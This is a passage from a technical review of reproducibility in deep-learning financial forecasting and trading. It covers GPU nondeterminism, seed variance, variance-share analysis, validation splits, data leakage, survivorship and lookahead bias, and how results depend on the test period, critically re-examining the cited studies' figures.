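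For example, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But if the computer adds −100,000,000 and 1 first, the exact answer, −99,999,999, has too many digits to store, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

Training involves a huge number of such sums because each gradient adds up contributions from many examples and days. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor (GPU) may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts. Some routines add each part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on tiny timing differences that vary from run to run. *Mojo* (2026), which looks at computing tools for finance, adds that the software may select a different routine for the same layer in consecutive runs.

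According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), matrix multiplication typically gives the same result every time on a single device. However, a different GPU model may add the numbers in another order.

After the first training step, two runs with the same seed may therefore differ in the last digits of some weights. To see how this can grow, take again the single weight with the loss $a\theta^2/2$ that illustrated the learning rate. If the weight differs by $\delta$ between the runs, one step of gradient descent changes the difference to

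$$\delta \leftarrow (1 - \eta a)\,\delta.$$

The difference shrinks when $a$ is positive and the learning rate $\eta$ is not too high, but grows at every step when $a$ is negative, meaning that the loss curves downwards like the top of a hill. A neural network's loss usually curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% per training step, it would reach one part in ten after about 1,400 steps, or just over three epochs with Sitaula and Opitz's training data and a batch size of 8. Differences do not grow this steadily in real networks, but the effect can be large. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing the initial weights by a single bit led to vastly different final models.

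### What deterministic settings cost

PyTorch has a deterministic mode that replaces variable routines with repeatable ones and stops with an error if no repeatable version exists. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. *Mojo* estimates that the mode typically makes the software two to five times slower.

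Ordinary processors have similar limits. Intel's math library returns identical results only if the program, the instruction set and the number of parallel threads stay the same. Keeping the instruction set fixed can cut the library's speed by more than half.

Deterministic settings help with finding bugs and checking a published number. But in the time one deterministic run takes at a fifth of the normal speed, a researcher could do five ordinary runs with different seeds, which would give a better idea of how well the method works.

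### A portfolio network trained 100 times

Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, measured how much trading results vary with and without a change of seed. Their network chooses a portfolio rather than forecasting prices. It is trained by reinforcement learning, trading on past data and adjusting its weights according to the returns.

Each day, the network receives the previous 20 days of data on 70 features for each of 103 Taiwanese shares. It assigns a weight to every share, and the portfolio holds the 15 with the largest weights. The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. The training data run from 2016 to 2021, the validation data from 2022 to 2024, and the test data from January 2025 to July 2026.

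Lin and colleagues seeded every source of randomness and confirmed that two processes with the same seed built identical initial weights. They then trained the network five times with the same seed on the same device. The test excess return, meaning the return minus a benchmark's return, ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%. If the benchmark is buying and holding all 103 shares, as in most of the paper, $100 would have become $257 in the worst run and $647 in the best. An advantage of 0.27% a day, compounded over the 345 days of the test, would produce that gap.

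Lin and colleagues write that the five runs with the same seed cover 70% of the range across 100 different seeds. That can't be right if "range" means the gap between the worst and best results. One of the 100 networks returned 2,222% and the median was 189.7%, so the full range is more than 2,000 percentage points, and the five runs cover less than a fifth of it. They may mean that 70% of the seeds gave results between the worst and best of the five runs. Even so, much of the variation that researchers would normally attribute to the seed can occur when the seed stays the same.

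Lin and colleagues attribute the differences to the order of arithmetic on the GPU, and report that fixing this order makes runs with the same seed repeatable. They also suggest, but did not test, that the differences might grow when a rounding error decides which of two shares with almost equal weights enters the portfolio. The network learns from its own trades, so a different trade also changes the data for the next update. An LSTM forecaster's training examples stay the same whatever it predicts, so the size of the effect may be different in price forecasting.

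The networks also had too little skill to make their results consistent. Lin and colleagues compared them with 200 random portfolios that traded about as often. The median return was 189.7% for the networks and 189.1% for the random portfolios. Twenty-nine of the 100 networks and 23 of the 200 random portfolios beat buying and holding, which returned 240.1%.

Since the medians are almost equal, the networks' higher success rate suggests that their returns were more spread out. This may be because a random portfolio regularly replaces all its shares, while a network can keep selecting the same few. A researcher who trained only one network would have had a 29% chance of reporting that it beat the market.

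Even small differences between portfolios can affect returns considerably. Lin and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a momentum rule, which buys the shares that have risen most over the past 60 days. Two runs with the same seed returned 183.1% and 280.8%, and only the second beat buy-and-hold. Across 14 pairs of runs that started from the same weights, the two portfolios shared an average of 13.67 of their 15 holdings, but their returns differed by up to 311 percentage points. The largest gap probably came from a pair with less overlap than average, since pairs with more similar holdings tended to have more similar returns.

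These figures come from an unusually strong market, which makes differences in percentage points look larger. All 103 shares also survived the whole period, so the absolute returns are overstated.

### How much of a tuning gain is luck

Lin and colleagues changed eight hyperparameters one at a time and trained five networks for each change. The best change, tripling the learning rate, improved the validation score by 13.4 points. But training five more networks with the original settings also improved the score, by 8.2 points, so luck alone could account for much of the apparent gain.

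They then trained 100 networks with the higher learning rate. The median validation score was 13.3%, against 6.0% for the original settings, so the improvement on the validation data was real. But on the test data, 35 of the 100 networks beat buying and holding, compared with 29 before, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### A benchmark where seeds hardly matter

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, by Nabeel Ahmad Saidd, reaches a very different conclusion about seeds. It compares nine architectures that use hourly data to forecast the closing prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices over the next 4 or 24 hours. Each combination was trained with three seeds, for $9 \times 12 \times 2 \times 3 = 648$ final runs. Choosing hyperparameters took another 270 runs, bringing the total to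 918.

ModernTCN, a convolutional network that applies the same filters across the whole input window, had the lowest RMSE in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. PatchTST, a transformer that processes the hours in short groups, came second overall, and the LSTM came last.

Saidd divided the variation in RMSE into shares for architecture, seed and everything else. The normalised versions of this analysis first rescale the errors within each asset and horizon to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

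| Errors analysed | Architecture | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 99.90% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Normalised | 48.32% | 0.04% | 51.64% |
| Normalised, without the LSTM | 68.33% | 0.02% | 31.66% |

From this, Saidd concludes that three seeds are enough and that choosing the architecture matters far more than choosing the seed.

### What the variance shares measure

Let $y_{mks}$ be the RMSE of architecture $m$ on asset and horizon $k$ with seed $s$, and let bars denote averages. In the standard form of this analysis, the sums of squares are

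$$SS_{\text{total}} = \sum_{m,k,s}(y_{mks} - \bar y)^2,$$

$$SS_{\text{architecture}} = 72\sum_m(\bar y_m - \bar y)^2, \qquad SS_{\text{seed}} = 216\sum_s(\bar y_s - \bar y)^2.$$

The factors 72 and 216 are the numbers of runs per architecture and per seed. Dividing each sum of squares by $SS_{\text{total}}$ gives its share, and the residual is the remainder.

Raw errors give most of the weight to assets with high prices. A good 24-hour forecast has an RMSE of about 1,600 for Bitcoin but 0.003 for the euro against the dollar, so the currency pair has practically no influence on the raw result. The LSTM also failed badly on Bitcoin, with an RMSE of 8,030 for four-hour forecasts, against 732 for ModernTCN. Without the LSTM, the sum of squares between architectures for these Bitcoin forecasts would be 99.5% smaller.

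Saidd acknowledges that the LSTM inflates architecture's 99.90% share of the variation in raw error. But the LSTM's own error also varies greatly between assets, and that variation belongs in the residual because the architecture is the same. Based on the published averages, architecture could account for at most about 17% of the variation if all 648 raw errors were pooled, or 27% if the average for each asset and horizon were subtracted first. The published figure looks more like the result for a single asset, since architecture's share is 99.86% for 24-hour Bitcoin forecasts alone.

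Price scale does not affect the normalised shares, but the LSTM still distorts them. Its normalised error is about 2.8 for four-hour Bitcoin forecasts and −0.2 for the euro, where it trained successfully. This inconsistency adds to the residual, which helps explain why the architecture share rises when the LSTM is left out.

### Where the run-to-run noise went

The seed share has a different weakness. It compares the average error of all runs labelled 123 with the averages for the labels 456 and 789. But a label does not bring the same luck to different architectures. To see the consequence, suppose two models have these errors:

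| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Model B | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Average | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Changing the seed changes each model's error by 2 and reverses which model is better. But the average error is the same for both seeds, so the analysis would attribute 0% of the variation to seed. Of the total sum of squares of 5, it would attribute 1 (20%) to architecture and 4 (80%) to the residual, although the entire residual comes from changing the seed.

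The test statistics in Saidd's paper show that the benchmark uses the same kind of seed share. For four-hour euro forecasts, architecture accounts for 97.44% and seed for 0.35%, which leaves 2.21%. If this remainder is the noise in the test for differences between architectures, the $F$ statistic should be

$$F = \frac{97.44/8}{2.21/16} = 88.2.$$

The published value is 88.4, and the small difference is due to rounding. The same calculation closely reproduces the published values for Bitcoin and the Dow Jones index. With only one asset and one horizon, the residual can only come from differences between runs. Adding the residual of 2.21% to the reported seed share of 0.35% therefore gives a total variation between runs of 2.56%, about seven times the reported seed share. For the Dow Jones, the total is 0.92%, compared with a reported seed share of 0.01%.

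Across the whole benchmark, the seed share would be tiny even if seeds mattered a lot, because each seed's average covers 216 runs, and lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out. If all 648 errors were pure chance, with no differences between architectures or assets, the expected seed share would be only about 0.3%. A share of 0.01% or 0.04% is therefore weak evidence of how much an individual network varies.

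A better measure compares each run with the average for the same architecture, asset and horizon:

$$SS_{\text{runs}} = \sum_{m,k,s}(y_{mks} - \bar y_{mk})^2.$$

This would separate luck from the tendency of some architectures to suit particular assets. Saidd attributes the whole residual in the normalised results to that tendency, but the residual also includes luck.

### What the seed plots add

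Saidd avoids this problem in one set of plots, which show how far each run's RMSE lies from the average for the same architecture, asset and horizon. Saidd reports that these deviations are negligible compared with the differences between architectures, and that the most accurate architectures also vary least from seed to seed. The broad conclusion therefore holds, because a change of seed would rarely make a strong architecture look like a weak one on RMSE.

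The differences among the best architectures are much smaller, though. For four-hour euro forecasts, the RMSEs were:

| Architecture | RMSE |
|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 0.00152 |
| PatchTST | 0.00153 |
| iTransformer | 0.00156 |
| DLinear | 0.00159 |
| TimeXer | 0.00161 |
| N-HiTS | 0.00170 |
| LSTM | 0.00179 |
| Autoformer | 0.00284 |
| TimesNet | 0.00298 |

Autoformer and TimesNet account for about three-quarters of the sum of squares between architectures. The published shares imply a typical standard deviation between runs of about 0.00011, pooled over all nine architectures, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. The top five probably vary less, since the plots show that accurate architectures are more stable, but a single run on a single asset would still be a poor way to rank them. ModernTCN's lead is more convincing because it recurs across many assets.

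The benchmark also cannot show how much two runs with the same seed differ, because it has only one run per seed for each combination. Saidd turned on some deterministic settings but not PyTorch's full deterministic mode.

### The failed LSTM and the missing baseline

The LSTM ranked last in this benchmark more because its training failed than because of any general weakness. Its four-hour RMSE was only 18% higher than ModernTCN's on the euro, but eleven times ModernTCN's on Bitcoin.

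For share indices, the LSTM's mean absolute error was 1,478 and its RMSE was 1,549. The two are equal only when all errors have the same size, so the forecasts were probably wrong by a nearly constant amount. This could happen if prices in the test period rose above those in the training data, as in Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's S&P 500 test. ModernTCN and PatchTST can largely avoid the problem because they rescale each input window by its own average and spread.

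LSTMs did much better in another large comparison. In *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained 16 architectures to trade daily futures and tested them from 2010 to 2024. They combined the positions from the ten seeds with the lowest validation loss. A plain LSTM achieved a Sharpe ratio of 1.48 before costs, and an LSTM with an added network for selecting inputs had the highest ratio, 2.40. PatchTST reached 0.75, slightly below the 0.77 of a simple linear model. The LSTM's failure in Saidd's comparison is therefore not a general result. But the two studies differ in data, training objective and score, so this one does not show which ranking is right for hourly prices.

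None of the nine architectures in Saidd's benchmark is a persistence forecast, so the RMSEs do not show whether even ModernTCN improves on repeating the latest price. The growth in error between the two horizons gives some indication. If prices follow a random walk, the squared error of a persistence forecast grows in proportion to the number of hours ahead. Averaged over all the hours forecast, it is $2.5\sigma^2$ for the 4-hour horizon and $12.5\sigma^2$ for the 24-hour horizon, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an hourly change. The persistence forecast's RMSE should therefore rise by a factor of $\sqrt{12.5/2.5} = \sqrt5$ from the shorter horizon to the longer one, an increase of 123.6%.

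ModernTCN's RMSE rose by 121.1% for Bitcoin, 121.4% for the euro and 121.7% for the Dow Jones. PatchTST's rose by 121.5%, 124.9% and 123.2%. We would expect increases like these if both networks had learned to forecast something close to the latest price. However, a forecast with a small, steady advantage at both horizons would show the same growth, so the increases don't prove that the networks learned this.

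The directional results fit this interpretation. Directional accuracy averaged 50.08%, and every combination of architecture, asset class and horizon fell between 49.58% and 50.92%. The architectures differed clearly in RMSE, but none predicted the direction of prices well enough to be useful.

### When the seed matters

Seeds usually matter little for the error of price-level forecasts, provided that the network trains properly and its error differs from those of competing models by more than a few per cent. They can matter a great deal for trading returns, especially when the test period is short or the strategy has little skill.

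Price errors vary little between runs because most of the error comes from the market, which is the same for every run. Two runs with almost the same RMSE may still predict opposite directions on many days, and a threshold rule then makes opposite trades on those days.

The effect on the Sharpe ratio depends on how similar those trades are. Suppose two runs have the same skill and risk, and the correlation between their daily returns is $\rho$. If returns are independent from day to day and the Sharpe ratios are not extreme, the difference between the two annual ratios over a test of $T$ years has a standard deviation of approximately

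$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{T}}.$$

| Length of test | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 18 months | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 15 years | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1 would normally count as a good result, so two equally skilled runs can easily look like a success and a failure in a six-month test. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), which uses 125-day test blocks, the Sharpe ratios of one model's best and worst seeds differed by as much as 4.39. The seed also determined which training examples the model received.

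*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) shows how the choice of seed can affect a comparison. The paper introduces a trading system called Agora and compares it with AlphaGen, which uses PPO to search for formulas that predict returns. With the same training settings and test data, AlphaGen had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another. Its average over three seeds was −0.76. Agora scored 1.87, but the full system ran with only one seed, so its variation across seeds is unknown. Agora's lead is 0.54 over AlphaGen's best seed and 2.6 over its average.

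AlphaGen's results varied far less between seeds in *AlphaSAGE* (2025) than in the Agora study. *AlphaSAGE* tested it on 300 large Chinese shares, with five seeds per method. Its Sharpe ratio averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with a standard deviation of 2.20 in the Agora study. The variation between seeds therefore depends on the test as well as the method, so researchers cannot assume that a figure from an earlier paper applies to their own test.

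The new method in *AlphaSAGE* averaged 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so its lead over AlphaGen is much too large for the choice of seed to explain. Another method, AlphaForge, averaged 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and its lead over AlphaGen is less certain. If the results are roughly normally distributed, comparing one run of each would put AlphaGen ahead of AlphaForge about one time in four.

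Within one study, some conclusions can depend on the seed while others do not. *QuantCortex* (2026) trained the same regression model with five seeds and used it to trade two groups of exchange-traded funds. For funds that track industry sectors, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was higher than a comparison portfolio's with one seed and lower with the other four. For funds that track countries, it was higher with all five. The effect of including trading costs had the same sign in all ten cases.

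## Data splits, leakage and the choice of test period

A researcher who has fixed every setting and seed still has to choose which days to train on and which to test on. Some choices let information from the test period reach the network, which makes the forecasts look better than they are. Even without such leakage, the same method can do well in one period and badly in another.

### Dividing a series of ten days

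The table shows how six methods would divide a series of ten days if each day were one example.

| Method | Training days | Test days |
|---|---|---|
| One chronological split | 1–8 | 9–10 |
| Random split | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 7 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, round 1 | 3–10 | 1–2 |
| Round 2 | 1–2, 5–10 | 3–4 |
| Round 3 | 1–4, 7–10 | 5–6 |
| Round 4 | 1–6, 9–10 | 7–8 |
| Round 5 | 1–8 | 9–10 |
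| Expanding walk-forward, round 1 | 1–4 | 5–6 |
| Round 2 | 1–6 | 7–8 |
| Round 3 | 1–8 | 9–10 |
| Rolling walk-forward, round 1 | 1–4 | 5–6 |
| Round 2 | 3–6 | 7–8 |
| Round 3 | 5–8 | 9–10 |
| Combinatorial cross-validation with one-day gaps, one of ten rounds | 1, 10 | 3–4, 7–8 |

Five-fold cross-validation cuts the series into five blocks, or folds, and tests the model on each one after training it on the other four. Each day is used for testing once, but in four of the five rounds the model trains on days that come after the test days.

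Walk-forward testing trains a model only on data from before the test period. An expanding window keeps all earlier days, while a rolling window drops the oldest ones. The choice of window can also change portfolio returns. Kashif and Ślepaczuk call the two versions anchored and non-anchored, and used the non-anchored (rolling) version because they considered it more robust. The 2020 survey *Applications of deep learning in stock market prediction* lists nine stock-prediction studies that used rolling windows.

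Combinatorial cross-validation tests on several blocks at once and repeats this for every possible combination of test blocks. With five blocks and two test blocks per round, there are ten combinations. Each block is a test block in four of them, so the researcher can assemble four complete test histories and see how much the result varies. In a short series, the gaps between training and test data remove much of the training data. If ten days are split into five blocks and the test blocks are days 3–4 and 7–8, one-day gaps remove days 2, 5, 6 and 9 and leave only two days for training. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) uses ten blocks, with eight test blocks per round and gaps of 21 days, which gives 45 combinations and 36 histories.

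No method can respect the order of time and also use most of the data for both training and testing. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proved this with a short argument. Suppose the earliest test day is day $p$ of $T$. The network that forecasts day $p$ can train on at most $p-1$ days, and all the test days lie among the remaining $T-p+1$. If $\alpha$ is the smallest share of the data that any round trains on, and $\beta$ is the share that serves for testing, then

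$$\alpha + \beta \le \frac{p-1}{T} + \frac{T-p+1}{T} = 1.$$

The chronological split in the table has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and both walk-forward versions have $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Five-fold cross-validation reaches $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, but only because its first round trains entirely on days after the test period.

### Why the gaps matter

Later training days do the most harm when they are close to the test days. Li showed this with 3,000 days of random returns, which nobody can forecast. The target was the total return over the next 20 days. For each test day, the model found the training day with the most similar recent returns and used that day's outcome as the forecast. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes should have been zero.

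| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Five-fold, days shuffled at random | 0.318 |
| Five-fold, unbroken blocks | 0.004 |
| Five-fold, unbroken blocks with 20-day gaps | 0.000 |
| Expanding walk-forward with 20-day gaps | 0.017 |
| Last 20% as test set, with a 20-day gap | 0.044 |

Only the first figure is clearly different from zero. Two 20-day returns that start one trading day apart share 19 daily returns. Shuffling puts almost every test day next to a training day, so the model can copy a nearly identical outcome. With unbroken blocks, it can do this only near the edges of the blocks. An LSTM copies neighbouring outcomes less directly, so shuffling would probably raise its score less.

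Researchers remove this overlap by purging, which deletes training examples whose target period overlaps the test days. They often add an embargo, which also deletes training examples from some days after the test block. Walk-forward tests also need a gap between the training and test data, because if the test starts on day 501, the 20-day outcome of day 500 consists entirely of test-period returns.

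Leaving a gap between training and test data can't remove every advantage of training on the future. A network tested on 2020 whose training data include 2021 was fitted to data from the market that followed the crash. Li therefore recommends walk-forward testing to find out whether a forecast would have made money at the time. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) uses purged cross-validation, with five days removed on each side of the test block, but for this reason repeats some analyses with a chronological split.

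### Windows built before the split

An LSTM's input windows overlap, so it matters whether the researcher builds them before or after splitting the data. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) compared the two orders in 480 experiments with a one-layer LSTM of 64 units. They repeated most settings ten times without fixing the seed. Their data were daily mean temperatures from January 2013 to April 2017, not prices.

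The table shows how many per cent lower the RMSE was when they built the windows first. All these splits kept the days in date order.

| Setting | 80/20 split | 70/10/20 split | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day window, forecast 1 day ahead | 0.16 | 1.93 | 3.68 |
| 7-day window | 2.27 | 2.75 | 7.17 |
| 3-day window | 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.81 |
| 10-day window, 2 days ahead | −2.46 | 1.64 | 19.29 |
| 10-day window, 3 days ahead | 2.56 | 4.97 | 20.51 |

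A simple chronological split causes little of this leakage. If the researcher builds the windows before splitting the data, the earliest test windows contain the last training days, but a real forecaster would know those values anyway. In 10-fold cross-validation, however, the network trains on the windows just after a test block, which contain days from that block.

The 20.5% figure is a rough guide to the effect of leakage. With windows built before the split, the 10-fold RMSE was 1.86 degrees for forecasts one day ahead but 1.68 for two days ahead. The longer forecast should be harder, so something other than leakage probably affected these results. The error of the clean two-day forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.47 between runs, which is larger than the 0.40 by which leakage appeared to lower the error. The clean version of 10-fold cross-validation also trains on blocks from after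 the test period, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit from training on later data.

The percentages may not apply to share prices. Temperatures return to the same range each year, so a network tested on the last year has already trained on similar values. Share prices can rise above anything in the training data, as they did in Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's test. Cross-validation would hide that difficulty, because most rounds also train on later, higher prices. The leak might be smaller for daily returns than for temperatures, because one day's return is of little help in predicting the next.

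### Scaling and inputs that look ahead

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how several data leaks change stock-trading results by introducing them one at a time. Their data covered 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones, with a walk-forward test for each year from 2016 to 2024. Each model ranked the shares by expected return over 5 or 20 days, and the strategy bought the top tenth. The first row below gives the LSTM's annual Sharpe ratio without leaks, after costs of 0.05%, and the other rows give the change from each leak.

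| Test | US, 5 days | US, 20 days | China, 5 days | China, 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Rolling inputs reach three days ahead | +4.67 | +4.94 | +10.31 | +6.83 |
| Trades at the same day's opening price | +4.26 | +4.57 | +7.64 | +8.01 |
| Trades at the same day's closing price | +0.21 | −0.08 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Scaling fitted on all data | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

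Scaling hardly matters here because it reveals only each input's average and standard deviation, which don't help predict which day a share will rise. It could matter more for a network that forecasts price levels, since the average of the whole series gives some indication of how far prices will rise.

Inputs that reach ahead are far more revealing. If prices follow a random walk with daily noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a forecaster who knows only yesterday's price has an RMSE of $\sigma$. One who also knows tomorrow's price can take the midpoint of the two, and the error becomes

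$$y_t - \frac{y_{t-1}+y_{t+1}}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1}}{2}.$$

Its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt2$, or 29% lower. Centring a rolling average on the forecast date, instead of ending it there, is the same mistake, even when the training set comes before the test set. The opening-price leak is similar, because the model uses the day's high, low and close to choose trades supposedly made that morning.

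Leaks also distort comparisons between methods. In the US five-day test without leakage, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.57, 0.32 higher than the LSTM's. When the inputs included future data, its lead grew to almost 16.

*The Illusion of Alpha* found a similar pattern, mostly in artificial data for 30 stocks. Scaling on the full sample had little effect, but rolling scaling that used data from up to 16 days ahead raised Sharpe ratios from 0.15–0.57 to 1.15–2.84. Random k-fold cross-validation raised the Sharpe ratio of XGBoost, another tree-based method, from 0.17 to 1.75.

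### Settings chosen on the test set

A researcher who tries many configurations and reports the one with the best test score has, loosely speaking, trained on the test set. That score partly reflects luck on the test days. Li notes that if $N$ equally good configurations have scores with a standard deviation of $s$, the best score exceeds the true value by up to about $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

In a one-year test, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of 20 independent strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. Configurations of the same network tend to make similar trades, so picking the best of them usually inflates the ratio by less, but still inflates it.

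The remedy is to choose settings on one period and measure performance on another. *KellyBoost* (2026), which builds portfolios with decision trees, chooses its settings on data from February 2003 to December 2012. It then freezes them and runs one walk-forward test from January 2013 to July 2026. The selection stage trains partly on data from after the dates being scored, which makes its scores too optimistic, so the paper uses them only to rank configurations.

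### Stock lists that omit failed firms

Many datasets contain only companies that survived to the end of the test period. Suppose that 98 of 100 shares return 8% in a year and the other two become worthless. The true average return is 5.8%, but a list of survivors shows 8%. The bias probably inflates the results of some strategies more than others, especially those that buy shares after steep falls, because the list omits shares that never recovered.

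To avoid sudden delistings, Lai (2025), in *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing*, kept 420 large US companies with data for the full test period. An investor at the start of that period could not have known which companies would qualify.

Companies can also be missing because they were bought. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* found 207 companies missing when it tried to extend its list of 2,000 Tokyo shares from 2022 to 2025. Of these, 204 had left through takeovers, management buy-outs or squeeze-outs, and only one had failed to meet the exchange's standards. Buyers often pay more than the market price, so leaving out such companies could even lower the average return. In *The Illusion of Alpha*, leaks of this general kind raised Sharpe ratios less than leaks over time did.

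### Pretrained models that have seen the test period

A pretrained model's training data may include the test period. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overlap improves stock-market forecasts. They used five types of numerical forecasting model, each with annual versions trained on data up to the end of a given year. They could therefore make the same forecast from the same price history with a version trained only on earlier data and with versions whose training data extended up to three years further.

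The versions trained on data from after the forecast date usually did worse. When models trained on US companies forecast US returns, these versions had a higher mean squared error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. The median increase was 5.9% of the error of a simple forecast based on the historical average. Adding the first year of data that extended past the forecast date raised the error by 5.65 percentage points on this scale, whereas adding the preceding year had lowered it by 0.72 points.

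Portfolios based on the later versions also had a lower certainty-equivalent return (the safe return that an investor would find equally attractive). The median drop was 1.77 percentage points a year in the US and 2.14 points in 13 other markets.

It is unclear why later data hurt performance, but Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships from later years may fit earlier markets poorly. The result also depends on the training data, since models trained on companies worldwide improved slightly with later data in the median US case. Each annual version was trained separately, so some of the differences may come from random variation in training.

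Language models give the opposite result. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found that models whose training data covered the outcome had a return advantage of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. One likely reason is that language models can memorise named events. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose by as much as 318% in one day in July 2020 after news of a government loan. A model trained on later news reports may recall the rise instead of forecasting it. A numerical model receives a series of returns without a name or a date, which makes recall harder.

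Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only on later events. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) starts its tests in May 2025, just after the release of the Qwen3 language model. However, its main test keeps only cases where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. A real forecaster could not have picked out those cases in advance. For the last of its three test periods, the paper also gives results for all cases.

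### When the test period decides the result

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* shows how much results can depend on the test period, even when a study takes care to avoid leakage. It tests whether adding a simulated quantum circuit to a neural network improves the ranking of 2,000 Tokyo shares. The study compares eleven models. Six are versions of the network in which the circuit is trained, frozen, replaced or removed, or in which the circuit's output alone determines the ranking. The other five are conventional models, including an LSTM, a transformer and LightGBM. Each day, a trading strategy buys the 200 highest-ranked shares and shorts the 200 lowest.

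The walk-forward test has four folds. In each fold, the models train on 500 days, use the next 60 for validation, skip 20 and are tested on the following 125. The gap is 20 days because some inputs use data from that far back. Each of the eleven models is run with five seeds, giving 55 results per fold.

The seed determines which 60,000 of about 190,000 labelled training sequences the model receives. According to the appendix, the same number also seeds PyTorch and NumPy, so the initial weights should change with it, although the main text describes the choice of sequences as the seed's only effect.

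Over the full 500 days, the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio between models was 0.17, and eight of the eleven models varied more than that from seed to seed. If the runs were independent, the choice of seeds alone would make equally good models differ by about 0.15. Within a fold, a model's standard deviation across seeds was between 0.15 and 1.70. The largest difference between models was 0.60, but this is not directly comparable with the within-fold figures, because it comes from five-seed averages over 500 days and they come from single runs over 125 days.

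The test period had an even clearer effect. In the second fold, which covered the market's recovery in 2020, 51 of the 55 cells had a negative Sharpe ratio. In the third, 52 of the 55 had a positive one. Two researchers who each tested on a different one of these folds would have drawn opposite conclusions about nearly every model. The 55 cells are far from independent, though, because all the models traded the same shares on the same days using the same inputs, so each fold is closer to one observation of the market than to 55.

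The paper also estimates the probability of backtest overfitting by repeatedly choosing the best of the eleven models on half of the test record and checking its rank on the other half. The chosen model ranked below the median on the other half 58% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, and the same procedure gave 53% for random strategies, so past rank was practically useless for choosing a model.

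For a second test on 2,000 US shares, the estimate was only 15%, but all nine models lost money. The low figure only means that the same models tended to lose least.

The rankings changed between tests, as these Sharpe ratios show.

| Model | Tokyo, 2019–2021 | US, 2019–2021 | Tokyo, December 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11 | −1.16 | 0.68 |
| Network without circuit | −0.01 | −1.44 | 1.83 |
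| Network with trained circuit | −0.09 | −1.46 | 1.49 |
| Network with frozen circuit | −0.10 | −1.46 | 1.51 |
| LightGBM | −0.42 | −0.67 | 0.49 |
| LSTM | −0.50 | −0.66 | 0.67 |

The LSTM came last of eleven in the first Tokyo test, first of nine in the US and seventh of nine in the second Tokyo test. The second Tokyo test covers only 135 days. An earlier run of the same study, using code the team had not saved, gave the transformer 2.34 on that test instead of 0.68.

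The comparison between the trained and frozen circuits was much more stable, with Sharpe ratios within about 0.02 of each other in all three tests. The two circuits made almost the same trades, so good and bad market periods affected both equally. The difference between two similar models tested on the same days can therefore be reliable even when their individual scores are not.

### Moving the test period with the model held fixed

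The same team also re-scored the saved predictions from its earlier paper, which had tested a quantum model on only 22 days. The annual Sharpe ratio on those days was 5.2, according to the public code. Over all 241 available days it was 1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 3.79. The team did not retrain the model, so the whole change came from the choice of days. A change of this size is not surprising, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over 22 days is about 3.4.

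Lai reports results for two test periods that both start in January 2013, one ending in November 2019 and the other in December 2021. The score is the average $R^2$ across the 420 companies. A positive value means the forecast beats the historical average return.

| Model | $R^2$ to November 2019 | $R^2$ to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | −0.25% | 1.83% |
| Two hidden layers | 3.36% | 4.45% |
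| Three hidden layers | 2.50% | 3.65% |
| Four hidden layers | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Five hidden layers | −0.47% | −0.23% |
| Linear regression | −22.51% | −24.64% |

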